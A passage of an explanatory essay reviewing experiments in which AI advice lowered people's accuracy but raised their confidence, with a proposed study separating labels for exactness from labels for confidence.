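In the first four experiments, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In experiment 4, the answer appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and the effect was about the same.

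When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. People with AI attempted more questions but answered fewer correctly, so some must have accepted the AI's answer when they would have been right on their own. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from an average of 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines this rise in confidence with a different experiment's fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In the experiment that measured confidence, those answers fell from 17% to 1%. Both rates may have been lower there because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

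Where money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%, so people should have answered only if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. With AI advice, their average confidence in experiment 2 was 73.5, so answering nearly every question made sense to them. But they got only 17% right. At that rate they would lose about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. Their main mistake was believing the advice, which a better payment rule alone could not have corrected.

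Money made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments showed this.

These experiments don't measure how AI affects accuracy in general. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got most of the questions right, though they failed on the hardest one. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct, and doing so would often be reasonable then. The advice also had no reliability mark, so the experiments can't show whether a label such as "unchecked" would have helped.

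People can also trust advice too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgment even when they knew how good their adviser was, and they lost the most when the adviser was excellent. The results may differ because people sometimes already have an opinion. Few people have a firm view on the color of a cartoon turtle, so they may accept any answer, whereas someone who has already made a judgment may be reluctant to change it. A good mark would have to help in both situations, by making people doubt guesses and accept calculated figures.

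### Labels for exactness and labels for confidence

No known study tests a label for exactness separately from a label for confidence. The closest is *Context, precision, and social perception*, by Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, which compared "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" and "fifty minutes" in two experiments. "About" marks an answer as approximate, so this comparison does vary exactness. But the experiments measured what people thought of the speaker, including the speaker's status, and not how far off people expected the number to be.

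The other experiments can't separate tolerance from confidence either. Fregosi and colleagues varied only the stated confidence. Gaertig and Simmons added intervals, which express both together. Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues varied the number of digits, which indicates tolerance, but people took it as a sign of confidence. This suggests that readers may merge the two unless a label distinguishes them.

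An experiment could test this directly. Researchers could tell people that a warehouse contains 4,812 items and label the number either "exact" or "within 50", and either "60% sure" or "99% sure". They could then offer each person two bets, one that the true number is exactly 4,812 and one that it is between 4,762 and 4,862, to see whether people understood both labels.

| Labels | Bet on exactly 4,812 | Bet on within 50 |
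|---|---|---|
| Exact, 99% sure | Large | Large |
| Exact, 60% sure | Moderate | At least moderate |
| Within 50, 99% sure | Small | Large |
| Within 50, 60% sure | Small | Moderate |

The third row, where the labels read "within 50" and "99% sure", is the most informative. If people bet heavily on exactly 4,812, they have taken high confidence as a sign of exactness. If they bet little on either outcome, they have taken "within 50" as a sign of doubt.
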